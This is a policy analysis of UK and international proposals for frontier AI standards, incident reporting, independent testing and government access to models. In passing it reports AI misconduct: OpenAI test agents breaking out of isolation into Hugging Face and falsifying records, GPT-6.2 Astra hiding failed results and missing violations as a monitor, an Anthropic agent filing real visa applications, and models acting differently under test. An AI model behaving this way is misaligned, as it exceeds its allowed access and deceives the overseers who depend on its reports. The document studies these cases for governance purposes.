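Others think harms that are already happening should come first. Lammy warned about fraud and repression in his 2025 General Assembly speech, and Burnham himself expects AI to disrupt jobs. Standards for testing frontier models would do little about any of these. A global agreement may not be the best tool even against AI-assisted hacking. AISI says the most effective response is still ordinary good cybersecurity practice. A government can promote that at home without other countries' agreement. This seems to me a good objection to presenting global standards as the answer to every worry about AI, but a weaker objection to having them, because a duty to report incidents would help with both current and future attacks.

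The most serious doubts come from people who accept the danger and think standards are too weak to address it. A week before the speech, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). PoliticsHome's July opinion piece *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argued that Britain had to prepare for systems that even their creators cannot reliably control. Hits Radio reported that Davey wanted an international safety agency and a treaty to pause the development of superintelligence. Jones also wanted a treaty, though not a ban on innovation. Ritchie called on Burnham to begin at home by introducing the binding rules that Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised for the most powerful developers.

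A ban would still require the difficult work of writing standards. For it to have much effect, governments would have to agree on a detailed definition of superintelligence and get access to companies' work to check that nobody was building it.

The critics have a stronger case when they question what a standard can achieve. A standard is only as good as the test behind it, and the institute's own directors say that nobody has a reliable way to show that a more capable system is safe. Governments can require developers to disclose what they know, report incidents and let outsiders check their work, but passing a safety test written today would be weak evidence that a system is safe.

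Another danger is that the rules will copy current practice. People who test frontier models commonly left internet access on and filters off, as AISI says in its defence. A standard that experts had based on common practice in June would have permitted the test that went wrong in July. The institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's unauthorised actions as they happen.

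## What the global standards would require

Burnham wanted his "single set of global principles and standards" to give governments transparency and access, help them prepare, and make AI development safe. Whether anyone could hold a company to these standards depends on which kind of document governments choose, and five kinds already exist for AI.

| Form | Existing example | Who checks compliance | Cost of failing |
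|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | The G20's AI principles of 2019 | Nobody | None |
| Technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | Private auditors | Losing a certificate |
| Company commitment | The White House's Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Auditors the companies hire | Bad publicity |
| Binding rule | The EU's AI Act, with its code of practice | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
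| Treaty | The Council of Europe's AI convention, 2024 | Governments report to one another | Diplomatic pressure |

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. To get a certificate, an organisation has to adopt an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess the risks of its systems and record how it deals with them. An outside auditor reads these records and interviews staff but doesn't have to test any models, so a well-run company could pass and still release something dangerous. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

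The EU has gone furthest in backing detailed standards with a law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but still has to comply with the Act in some other way. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself and, since August 2026, impose fines. Of the rules now in force, these are the closest to what Burnham described, though they cover only companies that put their models on the European market.

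American companies have made their promises to the White House instead. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories of the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan that relies on independent audits and the companies' own controls. The plan had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reports that by 31 December each company will form a team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a board meeting on compliance.

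Anyone will be able to see in January whether Meta has hired an auditor, which makes these promises easier to check than most AI diplomacy. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company could keep all of the promises without making a model any safer. Euronews put the difference from Brussels bluntly in its headline, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the same self-regulation a mostly positive step, though one that leaves questions open.

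For AI, a treaty is not currently the strongest of the five. Britain, the United States and the EU all signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, but it binds only governments that ratify it. It has no inspectors, lets each of those governments decide how to apply it to private companies, and doesn't require any of them to apply it to national security.

The forms can also build on each other. Under the 2008 approach that Burnham cited in New York, leaders would agree on principles, specialists would turn them into standards, and each country would make the standards binding at home. If any of these steps failed, companies would have no binding global standards to follow.

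### The Manchester Compact

Burnham set out the terms of his September pledge on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails during Britain's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office published a short version the same afternoon, and Byrne's transcript includes Burnham's own account of the guardrails.

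| Guardrail | The published version | What Burnham added |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene | There must be control "at every level" |
| Transparency | Governments and the public learn about the risks; developers share what they know and report incidents quickly | Nothing of substance |
| Independent verification | Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks | The experts might be "embedded within the AI labs" |
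| AI for good | The public can trust that AI serves science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it | Developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors" |

All four are principles, as Burnham called them in front of the committee. None defines a developer or an incident, or sets a limit that a company could exceed. Burnham said "we" must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, but "we" could mean the company running the system or the government of the country it is in. A company will readily agree to keep an off switch, but it may be less willing to give one to a minister.

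The aims have also shifted since September. The Compact includes both transparency and safe development. But in New York Burnham wanted access so that governments could prepare, whereas the Compact assigns the checking to independent experts, who may or may not work for a government. None of its guardrails covers preparedness, which appeared instead in that day's domestic announcements. These included a review of every department's cyber defences and another £500 million from the Budget, to be shared between testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

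Burnham told MPs that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom here" and that the four principles were meant to start a conversation. The government said the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards "for discussion" before the G20 summit in Miami, which Faisal dates to 14 and 15 December. The details will be a proposal that no other government has accepted. They had not appeared by 2 December, when Faisal described them as forthcoming.

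The institute can build on technical guidance it published in October on weaknesses in how developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). But its letter to Burnham of 29 November suggests how hard the job will be. The directors wrote that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times) and that control over development could pass to AI systems while people's ability to monitor them weakens. The two passages that Burnham read to MPs describe this danger but contain no recommendations. The institute also told him that nobody can show a more capable system to be safe, yet it is supposed to have a draft of what safety requires about two weeks after the letter.

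### Stepping in when AI goes wrong

The control guardrail combines three demands, and some are more achievable than others. Stopping a system is the easiest to write a standard for. The standard could require each developer to name the people with authority to halt a group of agents, set a time limit in minutes for halting them, and run unannounced drills to show that it can meet the limit. An inspector could time the drills. The standard should cover systems that a company uses internally as well as its products, since companies now do much of their research with agents that the public never sees.

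Noticing that something has gone wrong is harder. A standard could require developers to record every action an agent takes in a log the agent cannot alter. Examiners could then plant known violations in the logs and count how many the company's monitors catch. But companies run too many agents for people to read the logs, so the monitors are increasingly AI systems too. According to Faisal, the institute told Burnham that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also read the written reasoning behind the actions.

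The reviewer performed worse when it had more information. It may have been misled by a plausible excuse, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm that. How bad a 19% miss rate is also depends on how well the violations were hidden. Still, a regulator that required AI monitoring without setting a minimum catch rate would be requiring very little, and there is no agreed minimum.

Making AI do what people want is an open research problem, so a standard could only require developers to show what they had tried and how well it had worked. That information would be useful, but it would not provide the control that the guardrail is meant to ensure.

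Existing rules on control mostly leave the details to the companies. The six signatories of the White House commitment will each write their own minimum controls by the end of January. Three US government bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published practices in October for preparing for and responding to incidents, but these are voluntary too. Britain has no law on any of this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which MPs published 12 days before Burnham announced the Compact, lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

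### Reporting risks and incidents

Transparency is the closest of the four guardrails to becoming a usable standard, because several governments have already drafted one. A reporting rule has to define an incident, specify who receives the report and set a deadline. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

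Washington has been more insistent about incident reporting, but vaguer about how it should work. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how an Anthropic model, asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, found the practice version broken and used the real one. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, although there was not yet anywhere to send the reports, and put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting system.

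The visa applications didn't hurt anyone, so a rule covering only injuries or damage would miss them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from an AI governance research group, recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements to protect companies that report early. Aviation is a helpful precedent. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence and, within limits, avoid a penalty. Their reports have helped investigators learn about dangers even when flights landed safely.

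British ministers plan a 24-hour deadline of their own in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require organisations such as hospitals and energy companies to report serious attacks on their systems. As the government describes the Bill, it would not make an AI developer report that its own agents had attacked somebody. Nearly three months before the Compact, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements applied to the Hugging Face break-in and whether he thought them adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The business committee's report lists the lack of compulsory incident reporting as another gap, which at least partly answers her question.

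Common rules would help companies as well as governments. The same event can currently be reportable under EU law but not under California law, and the US federal government is still designing its process. A single definition of a reportable event and a single reporting form would save lawyers a lot of time and give investigators records they could compare.

Even with reporting deadlines, a company with poor monitoring would have less to report, because the deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident. It can also be hard to establish which agent attacked an outsider, or whose agent it was. GovAI wants rules to make attribution more reliable and to specify what data developers have to keep, since without the data there may be nothing to investigate. When developers disclose risks rather than incidents, they should tell the government if a model can help design a pathogen,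 but the public version of the report should not explain how.

### Letting outsiders check

SecureBio's recent testing of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows what independent verification involves. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, access to the model on 26 October, about three weeks before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers received several versions, including one with every biological safeguard removed. This let them separate what the model could do from what the safeguards stopped.

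OpenAI protects the model in two layers. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate software, called a classifier, screens for dangerous biological content. When the testers turned the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that are supposed to catch dangerous orders. Earlier models had refused. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably never have encountered the weakness directly. Still, the testing found a failure in a backup safeguard, and OpenAI fixed it before release.

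A standard could copy the conditions that made this work. It would specify which versions the testers get, how many weeks they have and what they may publish. It would also need to set out who chooses and pays them. SecureBio tested one kind of danger, at a time and on terms OpenAI had agreed to, and a company that expected a bad result could choose not to invite any testers.

The standards would also have to specify what happens when testers object to a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an American proposal that would require a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed a deadline. The institute points out that such a requirement would be only as effective as the evaluator's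 staff and equipment allow. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, a government could do the testing itself faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. That seems right for now, but it would work poorly in a global agreement because most G20 governments have nobody who could do the testing. Burnham's offer to open the AI Security Institute to other countries may therefore matter more than the wording of the guardrail.

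Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for Burnham's idea of embedding experts inside AI companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. An embedded expert could see training runs and internal agents that pre-release tests don't cover. The risk is that someone who works with a team for a year starts to think like the team. Bank regulators have the same problem with supervisors who work inside banks.

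Checks by outside experts would not solve the technical problem that models increasingly recognise likely tests and may behave differently during them. An outside expert would see the same possibly misleading behaviour as the company, though with less incentive to accept a good result.

### Keeping models from people who would misuse them

The fourth guardrail is partly an aspiration, because nobody could audit whether AI is "a force for good". Building models for science and medicine can also conflict with keeping them away from dangerous people, since a model that is better at designing vaccines may well be better at designing viruses. The part about bad actors is more concrete. A standard could set a minimum refusal rate on a secret list of dangerous requests, require companies to verify customers before giving them access to the most dangerous abilities, and set security rules to prevent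 theft of the model.

Leading American developers already do some of this under the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. SecureBio's report shows two layers of protection working on a current product.

Open-weight models are harder to safeguard with these two layers. The classifier runs on the developer's computers, so people who download a model and run it on their own can leave the classifier out. Only the model's trained refusals remain, and anyone with moderate skill can train most of those away. Burnham's wish to concentrate models in good hands is therefore hard to reconcile with releasing the weights of a dangerous model, and he did not say whether the Compact would forbid such releases.

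Burnham has reasons to avoid the question of open-weight releases. MPs on the business committee want stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed, and they note that Chinese developers in particular are producing open-weight models that are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. A rule against such releases would heavily restrict developers in China, whose agreement Britain needs. It would also hurt researchers and small companies that rely on free models. A possible compromise is to require the same outside tests before open and closed releases, but set a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open ones because they cannot be withdrawn. Governments would still have to agree on the limit, and open models are only months behind closed ones.

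### What the guardrails would have changed at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated. All the duties that follow would therefore have fallen on OpenAI, an American company. Britain signing the Compact would have made no difference to OpenAI unless the United States had also signed it and enforced its terms.

The control guardrail could have helped the most. It would have required OpenAI to detect that its agents were talking to each other and to stop them. The agents sent so many messages that their communication was conspicuous, and a monitor that raised the alarm early could have prevented the break-in. They falsified few enough of their records that accurate evidence would probably have remained. A standard might also have required OpenAI to check that its test tasks were possible, since many were not. This is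 a hopeful reading, though, because the investigators doubted that better security controls alone would prevent a repeat.

Transparency would have come too late to help Hugging Face, but it would have been useful to the next victim. Existing laws did badly at providing it. GovAI reports that California officials judged the incident to fall below the threshold for compulsory reporting. The state's definition mostly depends on death, injury or a raised risk of catastrophe, which helps explain the decision. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation or require OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers. The public learned what happened largely because OpenAI chose to let investigators in. A Compact standard that covered near misses and internal tests, and required an outside investigation, would have made that access mandatory.

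Whether independent verification would have caught the incident depends on its timing. A check before release would have missed it, because it happened during an internal test. An annual audit might have found a policy on isolating agents and approved it. An embedded expert with access to the test setup would have had a better chance of noticing the incident, if they happened to be looking at that experiment among many others.

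The misuse guardrail would have made almost no difference, because no criminal was involved and OpenAI was the kind of good actor that Burnham wants to keep control of such models.

Preventing the best-documented case of agents going wrong would have depended mainly on the control guardrail, which has the largest unsolved technical problems of any guardrail. That is a reason to write the incident reporting standard first, since governments know how to write it and the reports would help them write the other standards.

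### Objections from MPs and campaigners

In the same hearing, Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed the principles but asked whether the companies would really go along with them. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that the principles had come out of his recent conversations with leading figures in the labs, including Anthropic, and that even they were becoming worried about the lack of guardrails. His office says he had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

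It is good that they are talking, but worried executives also face pressure from investors and competitors. Byrne's example shows that the argument will be over disclosure. A company can let evaluators in, as the Compact calls for, and then decide what everyone else gets to read. Some redactions are legitimate, such as those that protect security details, but a workable standard would have someone other than the company decide which.

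The ten gaps identified by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee help show what Burnham left out. The Compact touches on incident reporting, independent verification and controls on internal use, but it has no counterpart to the committee's proposals to define acceptable risk, require evidence of safety before release, make developers liable for harm or protect whistleblowers. The missing definition of acceptable risk is the most serious omission, because an independent expert who finds a 2% chance of disaster needs to know whether that is acceptable. Whistleblower protection would be easy to add, and employees are often the first to know that a company has hidden something.

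The committee also wants a firmer agreement than a compact, a term with no fixed legal meaning. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could use the same G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. Unlike a summit statement, a convention could bind governments, but it would take longer to negotiate and each country would have to ratify it. Burnham has not committed to one.

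In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) had complained in October that the government presented itself as a leader while struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. The Compact addresses part of this complaint, because Burnham has chosen loss of human control as the main risk, ahead of jobs, fraud or propaganda. How far the rules should go is still undecided, and he has left much of that decision to the AI Security Institute.

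The institute is an awkward choice to draft the standards. It knows more about testing these models than almost any other public body, but it is not a regulator and relies on companies agreeing to show it new models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow louder. A developer that dislikes a strict draft could delay sharing its next model, but critics will say the institute was protecting its access if the draft is mild.

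## Government access to AI models and the question of British law

The AI Security Institute sees new models before release only because their developers let it. No British law makes a company hand over a model, and none written for frontier AI lets ministers stop a release. Burnham told the UN that fundamental decisions on AI "must be taken by elected governments", but developers mostly decide for themselves when to release a model. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House also wanted a say in who could test models before release.

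### How the institute gets access

Leading developers voluntarily let the institute test their models, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the institute was getting early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). That list does not include Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. The institute can download Chinese open-weight models once they are released, as anyone can.

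*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Royal United Services Institute paper, recommends that governments and developers use the same names for the levels of access that testers can have to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the replies, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the tester can examine the model's internal workings, including its weights, the numbers that training produces. Grey-box access is between the two.

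AISI gets more access than a customer would, including to models with some safety filters switched off, as in the July cyber tests it disclosed. Early access also leaves time to fix problems. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan described working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities "before they are widely used".

The institute has no power to insist on any of this. Ritchie, who wants a frontier AI regulator, points out that the institute cannot make a company engage with it, and can only advise a developer if it finds a serious risk. He compares it to an excellent fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the public assessment of a model's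 safety differs from the company's. Such a disagreement would be the hardest test of the system, because a developer about to launch a product has strong commercial reasons to prefer its own assessment.

So far the arrangement has suited the companies, which get free expert testing. Ritchie expects that to change as models become more dangerous, because a company that learns of a new risk from the institute and releases the model anyway could face negligence claims. Its lawyers may therefore prefer not to have the institute test the model. The dispute that began in September, however, seems to have had a different cause.

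### The model Anthropic withheld

By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had not taken part in pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The institute had been testing Mythos 5 only weeks earlier.

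Anthropic gave a partial explanation when it announced the model, saying that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad "as quickly as possible", according to Stan. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still collaborated closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week, according to AJ Bell. In that report, the spokesperson did not say why the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access.

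*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a fear in Britain that the US government alone would review frontier AI. It also reported concern about how little the Trump administration had disclosed of its own AI security framework. If both concerns proved justified, Britain would have to rely on the results of tests it could not inspect.

Politico published a fuller explanation on 24 September, two days after Burnham's speech. It reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. The official said the US should go first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy with every new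 frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

This makes it more plausible that Anthropic was doing what its own government had asked rather than dodging a safety test. The evidence is incomplete, because Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which reported only that the company appeared to have agreed. If the policy covered every new model, it is also odd that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, though perhaps the Americans had already finished with it. Testing second need not harm Britain much if the American tests are quick. The harm comes when a model goes into use before the institute has tested it, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

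On 22 September, while Burnham was asking the UN for "transparency and access", Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) interprets the White House request as applying to these models too. If that is right, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had left the institute out.

Hits Radio reported around the same time that British officials had threatened to legislate unless companies gave them full visibility of new models. That threat makes sense against a company that is reluctant to cooperate. It is less useful when the White House is reluctant, because a British law could punish Anthropic for complying with Washington's request but could not make Washington withdraw it.

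Britain eventually regained its access by asking for it. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release, and said Britain had worked closely with the US to arrange this. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan himself credited King Charles's recent AI summit with bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

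His caution was sensible, since the White House could make the same request again. The arrangement showed signs of working in November. The institute's letter to Burnham of 29 November drew on tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released only about a fortnight earlier. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the institute had early access.

### Which elected government?

Burnham presented his principle as a choice between governments and companies. Ritchie's best example of the problem is Anthropic's handling of the first Mythos model in the spring. The company judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave selected organisations early access so that they could secure their software. British businesses and public services had an interest in which organisations were selected. The institute reviewed the model's abilities, but British ministers had no formal influence over the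 selection.

The September dispute is harder for Burnham because the White House, which also answers to voters, decided who could see the new models, as he said an elected government should, and Britain lost out. Earlier in the year, the US government had also stopped non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release. Ritchie says Britain had no say in that decision and no equivalent power to respond with.

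The phrase "elected governments" therefore does not settle the case that matters most to Britain, in which a foreign government's decision about a foreign company affects people in Britain. Burnham needs a further principle, that a country exposed to a model's risks should be able to examine it wherever the developer is based. The independent checks in his Manchester Compact could allow this, but Washington would have to give up some of its control.

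Another question is which part of an elected government should decide. The business committee wants decisions about acceptable risk to rest with a government "accountable to Parliament". Much of the bargaining in September was between officials, companies and the White House, and the public learned about it from newspapers. Ministers who negotiate privately are still elected, but voters cannot easily judge a deal without seeing it.

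A system that relies on goodwill between government and companies gives an advantage to people who know both sides, but their loyalties are the hardest to check. In her September letter to Narayan, published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from being shared.

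### The inquiry in Parliament

Byrne, the business committee's chair, had trouble getting access to the institute itself. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* on 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that the committee had waited almost two months for a response to its July request for a meeting. The institute then offered a date in the parliamentary recess, when members would be away.

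On the day of Burnham's speech, the committee published its invitations to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions that MPs might ask. They include whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require testing before release. MPs might also ask whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deception by a model and evidence that human control was failing. MPs also wanted to know what would stop competition from lowering safety standards.

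All four companies appeared before the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of witnesses. The first panel was Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving, and included former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. MPs then put the first panel's evidence to Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman of Meta. De Zoete appeared last, with senior civil servants from the Cabinet Office and the business department.

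Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe", according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), and said senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". Byrne wants new rules, so his account is not neutral, and he did not say which company had taken which position on testing or reporting. But if the companies do disagree, ministers cannot easily cite united industry opposition as a reason to avoid a law.

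The committee turned the hearing into a long-term inquiry and published its first report on 18 November. The lack of any legal power to obtain models is the second of its ten gaps. The MPs thought that five approaches might be needed together:

- targeted laws against known risks
- a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are breached
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
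- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

The duty to prevent harm would probably change developers' behaviour the most, because they would have to keep looking for dangers that nobody has written a test for, even after their models had passed the required tests. Courts and regulators would have to decide how much effort was enough, which is difficult when even the institute doesn't know how to show that a more capable model is safe.

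Others had already called for new powers. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). The committee was concerned with a different set of harms, and its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), deals with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy.

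These groups all want a law, but they don't all want the same one. Rules for a handful of frontier developers would do little for someone rejected by a biased recruitment tool. Covering the whole supply chain would reach many more companies, but the rules would take longer to write.

### From a manifesto promise to international agreement first

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised the narrower kind, "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government at first seemed to be acting on this. According to Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI*, it agreed that AI needed its own legislation, said it would consult shortly, and planned to put what was then the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing.

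By July 2025 ministers had become less keen. When a member of Parliament asked about statutory powers for the institute, the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Under that approach a medical regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks. Narayan still listed this approach among the government's main policies in May 2026, according to Westminster Brief. It works reasonably well for a product with a known purpose, but it does little about dangers that arise before anyone has bought the product, as happened when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face.

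Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. Burnham then promoted him, which put him in a better position to argue for it. Narayan had been a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest ministerial rank, in the science department. Under Burnham he became a minister of state who attends Cabinet, in a post shared between the Cabinet Office and the business department. Burnham is also to chair an AI Cabinet Committee. Cabinet committees settle policy between departments, and their decisions bind the whole government. Having the prime minister as chair should make it easier to resolve disputes between ministers who want AI investment and ministers who want tighter controls.

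There was no AI bill by early December. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the previous week, and that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Officials were still undecided three weeks later. On 2 December Business Quarter reported that ministers were prioritising an international agreement over a dedicated AI law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would go ahead separately.

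### The case for legislating first

Ritchie makes the fullest case for acting at home without waiting for other countries. He thinks a country with its own rules enters negotiations with more to trade and better evidence of what works. A regulator that could refuse a product would also give Britain more bargaining power with companies. His proposal is fairly modest because it would mostly enforce what the companies promised voluntarily in Seoul, including testing before release.

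Starmer's government had a different view of how Britain could gain leverage. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, argued that Britain should make itself "an indispensable partner", and presented the institute as one of the country's world-leading strengths. The events of September and October partly support both sides. The institute lost access to Mythos 5.1 even though it was as good at testing as it had been in August. But by mid-October Britain had secured renewed access to new models without a law.

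How much leverage a law would add depends on what it covered. The simplest version would require the institute to test a model before it could be offered in Britain. That requirement would have had mixed results in recent cases.

| Case | Would the condition have applied? |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, available only to American organisations | No, because Anthropic was not offering it in Britain |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol | Yes, if offered in Britain; the companies would have had to submit them or delay the British launch |
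| OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face | No, because OpenAI was testing them internally |
| A Chinese open-weight model | On paper, but people in Britain could still download it |

The law would not have covered the model that prompted the debate. MPs on the business committee also want controls on internal use, which would cover more of these cases, but Britain would need American help to enforce them against a company in San Francisco. It could enforce them much more easily against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

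The lack of a British law also raises a question of credibility, because Burnham is asking other governments to hold developers to standards that Britain has not imposed on anyone, two years after his party promised to do so. Ritchie cites a poll in which 89% of the British public wanted an independent AI regulator, and another in which 79% of the people most hopeful about AI wanted stronger laws. Support on that scale would make a bill easier to pass, but it might shrink if the law meant waiting longer than Americans for new models.

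A British law could be passed faster than a G20 agreement because it needs only a majority in Parliament, which Labour has, while any G20 member can hold up an agreement. Ritchie accepts that a domestic law would not protect Britain from a pandemic caused by a model used abroad, but says many harms are more local. If a chatbot is too easily drawn into sexual conversations with children, Britain can keep it off the market whatever the United States decides.

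### The case for waiting

The main fear is that a law would lead companies to launch their models late in Britain, or not at all. Ritchie describes opponents who would remove every regulatory barrier to get the best models. They argue that if an American model helped someone create a new virus, Britain would want a model that could help find a cure. He answers that this argument holds only where defending is easier than attacking. Making a dangerous virus is easier than stopping one, so access to the model might not help much.

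His answer is less convincing for cyberattacks. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever gets it first, and the White House gave that reason for testing new models before its partners do. A law that delayed their arrival in Britain could leave British systems exposed for longer. Darren Jones, the former minister, thinks the government wants to stay "in lock step" with the United States partly because of the institute's special access. But the institute lost access to Mythos 5.1 when Britain had no such law, so not passing one doesn't guarantee access either.

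Ritchie gives more weight to the worry that a regulator would make companies less open with the institute, because anything they admitted might be used against them. He would keep the two bodies separate and strictly limit what they could share. The institute already keeps companies' secrets from the competition and communications regulators. These limits would probably reassure companies about minor problems, but the institute seems less likely to keep a severe danger secret from the one body with the power to act on it.

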